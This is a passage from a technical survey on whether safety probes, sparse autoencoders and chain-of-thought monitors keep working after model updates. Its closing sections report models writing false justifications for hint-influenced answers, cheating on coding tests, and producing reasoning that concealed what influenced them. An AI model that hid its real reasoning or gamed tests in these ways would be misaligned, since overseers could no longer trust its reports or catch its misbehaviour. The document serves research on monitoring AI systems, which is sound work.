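| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Duan argues that fine-tuning may displace personal data, a narrow detail of the text, more easily than a broad idea such as harm. But the probes that started with the lowest AUC also lost the most, which may be partly because the same turn lowers an AUC near 1 by less. In the two-dimensional example, where the groups start two standard deviations apart, a 45° turn lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84. If they started four standard deviations apart, the same turn would lower it only from 0.998 to 0.977.

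The order is different at a strict threshold that allows 1% false alarms. The median share of cases that the probes caught fell by 12 percentage points for high-stakes situations, 10 for harmful requests, 7 for personal data and 3 for refusal. At a strict threshold, a probe with a high AUC may therefore still catch fewer cases after an update.

In most cases the information was still in the activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. For example, if an update lowered a probe's AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, a new probe with that recovery would reach 0.898. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new probes for detecting true statements in OLMo-3, a family of open models, made fewer errors after post-training than before it. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model.

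### Why other tests found smaller losses

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17–35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

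Turns of this size also cause only small losses in the two-dimensional example, but the size of the turn did not predict which probes would lose accuracy. Based on the turn alone, the probes for the reasoning models should have kept 82–86% of the separation between the groups, but they kept 88–98%. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and scatter unevenly, so a single angle is a poor substitute for testing the probe. A probe that transfers well also keeps its existing faults. On a second test set, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

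Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates, and the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. Even in their LoRA experiments, the median drop in AUC was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each model, while Duan tested the same six layers throughout. At the layers they had not chosen, the AUC fell by as much as 0.106.

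The results may also depend on which tokens' activations the probe reads. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, while Duan used only the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer begins. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for the authorship of a text transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read activations within the text. At the last position, even probes trained and tested on the same version worked less well after post-training in four of six model families. But token position alone does not explain the results, because Duan's probes on the model's responses lost more than those on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030). Shire and Kim could not separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training.

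How long a probe keeps working may also depend on the stage of the model's training at which the probe was trained. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions at different stages of OLMo's training. The direction in the base model differed from those in the post-trained versions by about 44° in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion-parameter one. The post-trained versions differed from each other by less than 4°. A probe trained after the first round of post-training may therefore keep working through later rounds better than one trained on the base model.

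### Predicting which probes will fail

Retesting every probe after each update requires labelled prompts and computing time. Duan tried to predict the change in AUC from information a team has before it tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and how clearly the old activations separate the two classes. Duan trained standard models, such as random forests, on past updates and compared their predictions with those from simple averages, such as the average drop in AUC for the same type of update and layer.

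Duan then left one group out of training at a time and predicted its results. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

| Left out of training | Best simple average | Best learned predictor |
|---|---:|---:|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One type of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

When a team could retest only 30% of the cells, retesting those with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler methods did.

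The result for unseen families of updates is less impressive than it looks, because when Duan left out LoRA, the training data still included merged LoRA, which had made almost exactly the same probes fail. The improvement was smallest for an unseen model, which is the case a company would face when using the predictor on its own model. The predictions can help a team decide what to test first, but Duan does not suggest using them instead of tests.

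### Repairing a probe without new labels

Duan's repair uses a matrix to turn the activations back, as in the two-dimensional example. Each combination of model, update and layer needs its own matrix, which Duan fitted on unlabelled prompts that were not in the test set. Of the 216 cells, 111 needed repair. This method repaired all of them, so Duan never had to adjust the scores or train on new labels.

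A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Typical results were much better than this lenient standard. The probes for personal data had lost 0.13–0.15 AUC, and the repair returned them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The probes for harmful requests ended slightly above their original 0.951. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching the two model versions correctly.

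The method needs activations from both versions for the same prompts. A team that has deleted the old model cannot produce its activations, but saving them in advance takes only 41 megabytes per layer for 5,000 prompts, with one activation of 4,096 two-byte numbers per prompt. A customer who uses a model through a vendor's interface usually cannot get activations from either version.

The evidence comes from a single author, Duan, who tested two models much smaller than those in major AI services. The high-stakes probe used artificial prompts. Duan tested only quantization and LoRA-type fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether one matrix could repair a probe after a company trains a new model from scratch.

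### When the threshold fails but the AUC does not

A company that screens prompts with a probe, as Google does in Gemini, has to choose a threshold for flagging them, and AUC does not show whether that threshold still works after an update. Shire and Kim set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it unchanged through the update. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 tests and fell by more than half in one other.

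Moving a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised the false-alarm rate the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. In a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. After a later Mistral update, the probe instead missed more harmful prompts, catching 36.5% rather than 73.8%, although its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes was stale.

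The average and spread of the harmless scores explain most of these changes. If the scores are roughly normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false-alarm rate at threshold $T$ is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the two-dimensional example, a probe with a threshold of 1.33 flags 1% of harmless inputs. If an update moves the mean score of harmless inputs from −1 to −0.5 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the same threshold flags 6.4% of them.

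Shire and Kim turned this formula into a check that runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model, estimates the new rate and raises an alert if the rate has at least doubled or halved. Across all the layers they tested in their first group of updates, the check caught 92% of such changes and raised no alert in 90% of the other cases. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2% of the changes.

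Recomputing the threshold from the same harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests, but detection did not always recover. For the Mistral chat model, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the recomputed threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

A team that repairs a probe by turning the activations back should also reset its threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, this repair preserved the AUC every time, but the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a ridge matrix and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. These tests used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and only one of the 18 showed a large fall in false alarms, so they provide little evidence of how often updates make probes miss more harmful prompts.

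### Moving a probe to a different model

When a company replaces its model with an unrelated one, the old probe's direction has no meaning in the new model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, but when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary trivia probes between them, the probes did no better than guessing.

Their solution is to describe each input by its distances to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers of a model into one long vector, $g(x)$, and measure the angle between the input $x$ and each anchor $a_j$:

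$$R_j(x)=\arccos\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_j)\|}\right).$$

If two anchors point at 0° and 90° in one model and an input points at 30°, the input's distances to the anchors are 30° and 60°. If another model has the same arrangement rotated by 60°, the anchors point at 60° and 150° and the input at 90°, so the distances are unchanged. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 distances per input, regardless of the model's size, and a probe trained on one model's distances can be used on another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, which requires no labels.

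The table compares probes tested on the model they were trained on with probes moved from another model. For each move, the researchers chose the source probe that had worked best on the other models in their pool.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | Moved from another model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, science (SciQ) | 0.994 | 0.993 |
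| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Without this choice of source, the average AUC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, the model that answered these questions least accurately. Probes from every other model performed close to chance on it, although a probe trained on its own activations worked well. The maths probes failed similarly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where they scored 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model. A company needs some labelled examples from the new model to find such failures.

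The method also reduced the drop in AUC when the researchers updated a model instead of replacing it. They trained probes on two Qwen models to detect unsafe prompts, then quantized the models or fine-tuned them on refusal data. For this test, they joined six layers instead of all of them. The table gives the changes.

| Model and update | Ordinary probe, one layer | Distances, six layers joined | Distances, one layer |
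|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B, quantization | −0.023 to −0.036 | −0.003 | −0.023 to −0.026 |
| 3B, LoRA or QLoRA | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.040 to −0.074 |
| 7B, quantization | −0.002 to −0.003 | −0.001 to +0.001 | −0.002 to −0.004 |
| 7B, LoRA or QLoRA | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.001 to −0.012 | −0.065 to −0.130 |

Much of this improvement may come from combining six layers rather than from using distances to anchors. The researchers compared the updated model's activations with the anchors' old ones, so a turn would change the distances. In the example above, the input would point at 90° while the anchors stayed at 0° and 90°, giving distances of 90° and 0° instead of 30° and 60°. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model should have helped, but for the six-layer probes it made little difference in some tests and increased the losses in others. On the 7B model, distances from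 a single layer did worse than ordinary probes after most of the fine-tuning runs. The comparison did not include an ordinary probe that uses all six layers.

The distances also take more work to compute. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, comparing one token with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications, while an ordinary probe on one layer takes 4,096. That is still much less than running a second language model takes, but the serving engine has to provide activations from every layer.

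Other methods train adapters or mappings to connect models. ACT-ViT, a system for detecting hallucinations, trains a small adapter for each language model and feeds the results into one shared network. Oozeer and colleagues instead train a separate mapping for each pair of models, which they use to transfer steering. Duan's matrix is a simple mapping of this kind between two versions of one model. Connecting ten models in every direction would take 10 adapters or 90 pairwise mappings, whereas the anchor method trains neither and only needs each model to process the anchors. Unlike the anchor method's fixed distances, a trained adapter or mapping can adjust to the particular differences between two models, but it may need retraining whenever one of them changes.

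### Changes caused by batch size and precision

A probe can classify the same input differently even when nobody has updated the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and it changes constantly in a serving engine.

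Khatri (2026) measured the effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, using 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected spam or the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri trained them with a batch size of 4, then tested them with batch sizes of up to 16, using 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. The table compares pairs of runs on the same examples.

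| Where the probe reads | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| End of the prompt | 0.04 points | 0.08% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 points | 0.87% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 points | 1.64% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 points | 2.76% |

The change in accuracy understates the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at the 20th token, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 14 of 1,000 verdicts become wrong and another 14 become right, accuracy stays the same even though 28 verdicts have changed.

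Most of the changed verdicts came from changes in the generated text. A tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model writes, and the rest of the answer then differs. With bfloat16, changing the batch size led to a different token at position 20 in 25% of cases. By that position, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had not. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

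One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can store. Most of the recorded values were unusable. A team that changes the numerical format should check for unusable values before testing its probes.

To get a baseline for measuring an update's effect, a team can run the old model twice under normal serving conditions and count how many verdicts change. If 3% change between those runs and 4% change after an update, the update may have had little effect. Khatri's figures are only a rough guide to this baseline, because the tasks were easy and production batches are often much larger than 16. Safety probes often use strict thresholds on harder cases, where small score differences could change more verdicts.

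## Do learned features carry over to a new model version?

After an update, an old sparse autoencoder (SAE) can often still rebuild the model's activations, but its features may respond to different text than before. The update may also add features that the old SAE lacks. A probe has only one direction to check, whereas an SAE can have hundreds of thousands, each with its own label.

### How an SAE becomes stale

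An SAE encodes an activation $a$ as feature strengths $f_i(a)$, then uses the feature directions $d_i$ to rebuild it as $\hat a=b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(a).$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat a$, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Suppose an SAE has two features, one labeled "court cases" with direction (1, 0, 0) and one labeled "computer code" with direction (0, 1, 0). It reconstructs the activation (3, 4, 0) exactly, using feature strengths of 3 and 4. If an update adds a concept along the third axis, the activation might become (3, 4, 2). The SAE still produces (3, 4, 0), which misses 14% of the new activation's squared length. The size of this error shows that the SAE is missing something, but doesn't identify the concept.

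If the update instead swaps the directions for court cases and code, the SAE still reconstructs every activation perfectly, but both feature labels are wrong. A team therefore has to check separately whether the SAE reconstructs the new activations, whether each feature still responds to the same text, and whether the model has gained features that the SAE's dictionary lacks.

### Pruning and quantization

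Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights from the main attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 50 scores 5, so it ranks above a weight of 1 on an input of strength 2, which scores 2.

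The researchers then compared the old SAE with one trained from scratch on the pruned model and with pruned copies of the old SAE. In one test on Gemma, they replaced a layer's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model's predictions held up, with 1 as a perfect score. The old SAE scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824. The pruned copies scored 0.821 with a quarter of their weights removed and 0.775 with half removed. In this test, pruning a quarter of the SAE's weights nearly matched retraining it, but the unpruned old SAE worked at least as well as either.

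*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measures how individual features change under quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits. Duan ran Gemma-2-2B on the same 500,000 tokens at full precision and after quantization, then encoded both sets of activations with the same SAE. A feature "survived" if its strengths in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9, and was "damaged" if the correlation was below 0.5. The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

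| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | In between | Damaged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

When compressed to 7 bits, the model predicted text better than before, but nearly a fifth of its features no longer passed the test. A company that checked only the compressed model's perplexity would have missed these failures.

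The evidence about perplexity is weaker than the evidence about features. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test that gave it more context. Both are high for such a model, so the improvement at 7 bits might not appear under better test conditions. Duan also simulated quantization by simple rounding, while many production methods adjust the weights to reduce the error. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) extends the work to 4-bit activations and finds that the blind spot depends on how far the largest inputs exceed typical ones.

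A feature that fails Duan's test may still be useful. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding enough random noise to reduce the correlation between the probe's old and new scores to 0.9 would lower its AUC only from 0.92 to 0.88.

Strong features also survive much more often than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A team that monitors a few features can therefore choose strong ones.

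Duan's pruning test seems to contradict the results of Gupte and colleagues, since only 38.6% of features survived when Duan removed just the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights. Part of the difference may come from the pruning method, as earlier work cited by Duan found that Wanda preserves features better than removing the smallest weights. The two studies also measured different things. An SAE can reconstruct activations well while its individual features respond to different tokens, as in the example of the swapped directions.

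Almost every feature that failed at 6 bits also failed after pruning. The same weak features therefore seem vulnerable to both kinds of compression.

### Fine-tuning

Early tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on fine-tuned models gave mixed results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that an SAE kept working on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B but performed poorly on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b. The study suggests that some individual features may have carried over even on Gemma. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that SAEs often transfer from base to chat models.

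In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and applied an unchanged SAE to each. The table compares activations and SAE features before and after fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
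|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The features changed much more than the activations, especially at layer 22. The model trained on tool calls changed least, but it had only 50 training examples, compared with 2,000 for each of the others.

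Chopra interprets the gap as a change that is hard to see in the raw activations. This is possible because a large component shared by all activations can keep their similarity high. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 even though their second numbers are opposites.

But the SAE can also exaggerate small changes, because it sets a feature to zero when its value falls below a threshold. Suppose two features have strengths of 3 and 5.1, and the second has a threshold of 5. If fine-tuning lowers the second value to 4.9, the SAE records 0, and the similarity between the old and new feature vectors falls from 1 to 0.51. To estimate how much of the drop comes from the threshold, a researcher could add random noise to the old activations, matching the size of the change from fine-tuning, and encode them again. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates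 What They Remove* uses this kind of noise control for quantization.

### What a new set of SAEs costs

A company can avoid relying on an old dictionary by training new SAEs for every release. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. An SAE with 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers has 537 million weights, so training it on three billion tokens takes about $10^{19}$ operations. Training one SAE for each of 32 layers would take about nine days on a GPU that performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second.

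The computing time rises quickly for larger models. With a million features per SAE, activations of 8,192 numbers and 80 layers, the same calculation gives about two years on one GPU. The company also has to collect the activations, which would take ten eight-GPU machines six hours at Goodfire's rate for a trillion-parameter model.

Labelling may take more work than training. Even the smaller set has 2.1 million features, so a language model that reads 2,000 tokens of examples to label each one would have to process 4.2 billion tokens. Staff would then have to check the labels that matter and set new alarm thresholds.

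### Adapting the old SAE

Fine-tuning the old SAE on the new model's activations takes less compute than training a new one. Gupte and colleagues tested this over five generations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each generation only on text produced by the previous one, and trained a control series on the same amount of real text.

The unchanged SAE performed progressively worse on the series trained on synthetic text. The researchers explain this with a simplified, linear autoencoder that keeps only the directions in which activations vary most. If $P_0$ projects activations onto the old directions, $P_t$ onto the best current ones, and $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the current activations, the extra error from using the old dictionary is

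$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl[(P_t-P_0)\Sigma_t\bigr].$$

Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the autoencoder keeps only the first axis. Its error is 1. If an update rotates the activations by 30°, the error rises by $(4-1)\sin^2 30°=0.75$ to 1.75. Refitting the autoencoder brings it back to 1.

Fine-tuning the real SAEs also reversed most of the loss in reconstruction quality, but it did not always restore the usefulness of individual features. In Pythia, probes that could use all the SAE's features recovered, but probes limited to the best one, two or five features still performed worse than in the control series. The results for Gemma varied by layer and measure.

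The same linear model shows how this can happen. Let $z_1$ be the strength of "court cases" and $z_2$ the strength of "computer code". An adapted dictionary might instead contain

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The reconstruction is identical, and a probe that uses both features can recover $z_1$ exactly as $(z_1'-z_2')/\sqrt2$. But each feature mixes two topics, so the old labels no longer fit. In a real SAE, training for sparsity should discourage such mixing, because a text only about court cases would need two active features instead of one.

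Training a model only on its predecessor's output is also unusually damaging. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times the control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times. An ordinary update may cause smaller losses.

Another approach is to adapt the model to the SAE, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) does with LoRA. The SAE then describes the adapted model, so a company would have to deploy that model too or accept lower fidelity. SAEs can leave out a lot even without an update. The paper cites a case in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstructions, and GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

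### Differences between training runs

Separately trained SAEs are difficult to compare because they can differ even when the model is the same. Duan cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. If a team trains one SAE on each model version and a feature is missing from the second SAE, the model may have lost that feature, or the second SAE may have divided the activations differently.

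Duan avoided this problem by using one fixed SAE for both versions. This lets a team check old features but cannot reveal new ones. A team that trains a new SAE for each version can measure the normal variation between SAEs by training two on the old model with different seeds. If 60% of features match between those two, and 55% match between the SAEs for the old and new models, the update explains little of the difference.

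Some training methods make features more likely to recur across seeds. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that recurrence alone does not establish what a feature means. A team should also check whether the feature's label predicts its response to new text, including similar text that should not activate it.

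### Learning one dictionary for both versions

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one for both versions. Anthropic compares this kind of analysis, called model diffing, to the software tools that let a programmer review 50 changed lines instead of a million. For the same token, let $a$ be the old model's activation and $a'$ the new one's. The crosscoder computes one strength for each feature but gives it a separate direction in each version:

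$$f_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot a+w_i'\cdot a'+c_i),$$

$$\hat a=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad \hat a'=b'+\sum_i f_i\,d_i'.$$

The original form of training minimizes

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\|a'-\hat a'\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\bigl(\|d_i\|+\|d_i'\|\bigr).$$

A feature is shared if $d_i$ and $d_i'$ have similar norms. It is new if $d_i$ is close to zero and lost if $d_i'$ is close to zero. The two versions can have activations of different dimensions, as long as the team can match tokens between them.

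Crosscoder training can make a feature shared by both versions look new. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $s$ to one version's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $r$. The training loss is $(s-r)^2+\lambda r$, which is lowest at $r=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=2$, a feature that contributes 5 in the new version is reconstructed as 4. If the same feature contributes 0.8 in the old version, it is reconstructed as zero there, so it wrongly looks new.

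The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into one that seems lost and one that seems new. Splitting the feature doesn't change the penalty, because the penalty is the sum of the two directions' lengths.

BatchTopK training reduces both problems by limiting the number of active features in a batch instead of penalizing their strengths. This removes the penalty that shrank weak features to zero. It also favours keeping a shared feature whole, because splitting it would use two places in the limit instead of one.

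A team can also test each supposedly new feature by checking how much of it remains in the old model's reconstruction error, $e=a-\hat a$. It finds the number $\beta$ that minimizes the average of

$$\|e-\beta f_i d_i'\|^2.$$

In the example, the error is 0.8 and the feature's contribution to the new reconstruction is 4, so $\beta=0.2$. A feature absent from the old model would give a $\beta$ near zero. To detect a split feature, the team has to repeat the test on $\hat a$, because another feature already accounts for it in $\hat a$.

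### Comparing neurons instead

Researchers can also compare versions without a dictionary by looking at individual MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper, so its output has a clear meaning even though its inputs seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

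Fine-tuning keeps every neuron in its place, so a team can compare each one directly with its earlier version. This doesn't work for a model trained from scratch with a new seed, because the same function may appear in a different neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows project, reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. The project's comparisons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* gives similar evidence for directions in the residual stream. The researchers found a direction in base Llama-3.1-8B that increased backtracking in a reasoning model built from that base model. If updates mostly reuse existing parts, many old labels may remain a useful starting point, even though the updated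 model uses those parts in new situations.

The hidden-behaviour tests used models that researchers had trained to have unusual properties, and those changes may be easier to find than the changes in an ordinary update. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject creates strong biases in its activations, which reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these biases.

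Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at identifying harmful text. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports an estimate by Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpreting neurons individually can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may play a different role in combination with others. An update could therefore change what a group of neurons does while each neuron's label still seems correct.

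## Does a model's written reasoning stay informative across versions?

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text without a probe or an SAE, so they have nothing to refit when an update changes the model's activations. But the text can become less informative from one version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026.

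### Why written reasoning can be informative or misleading

Written reasoning is informative because a model needs it for long calculations. In a model with 80 layers, one forward pass can do at most 80 layers of computation in sequence. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in later passes. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the calculation can be up to 80,000 layers long. A model that solves a hard problem this way leaves part of its work in the text, where a monitor (usually a second language model) can read it.

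Nothing in training guarantees that a model's written reasoning is complete or true. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for a correct final answer, so the model earns the same reward whether or not its reasoning gives the real basis for that answer.

The Brazilian magazine article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether models' written reasoning is informative. In April 2025, researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

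Counting only explicit mentions of a hint may be too strict. Exame also cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures.

### How to measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) quotes a broader definition that also lets the monitor read the model's actions or activations.

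In OpenAI's tests, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the correct one. The question takes one of three forms:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to decide whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
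- Outcome tests ask about a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The score, called g-mean², combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. As the name suggests, it is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

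Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 coding tasks. A monitor reads only the model's reasoning and flags 30 of those 40 runs and 3 of the 60 honest ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.75 and its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.95, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.71. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because its TNR is 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

The researchers repeat the test with monitors that see only the model's actions and outputs, and with monitors that see everything. If the action-only monitor in the example catches 10 of the 40 cheating runs and raises 3 false alarms, it scores 0.24. That would mean the written reasoning contains a lot of evidence that is missing from the actions.

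Intervention tests are noisier because a single run cannot show whether the hint changed the answer. If a model chooses option B in 20% of runs without the hint and 70% with it, some of the hinted runs that end in B would have ended in B without it. OpenAI filters the cases to reduce this noise and leaves out a result if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

### What changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

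On average across the tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer reasoning. According to OpenAI, the gap was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra's reasoning was also empty or nearly empty more often.

The size of such a gap depends on whether researchers compare versions at the same reasoning length or at the same effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. Suppose two versions each score 0.8 for monitorability with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.6 with 500. If the old version writes 2,000 tokens at medium effort and the new one writes 500, monitorability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for a company that keeps the setting, even though the versions score the same at both lengths. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower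 on almost all the tests. Comparing versions at the same setting matters more to a company running a monitor, while comparing them at the same length helps researchers find the cause.

The length of the reasoning did not explain the whole decline. One test checked whether a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's monitorability on this test stayed lower than Sol's even when the reasoning was longer.

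Monitors given only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers on some tests more often acknowledged the hint or other added information. But monitors that were also given the reasoning did worse with Astra at most lengths, so its clearer actions did not make up for its less informative reasoning. OpenAI's production monitoring of Astra uses the reasoning, actions and outputs together.

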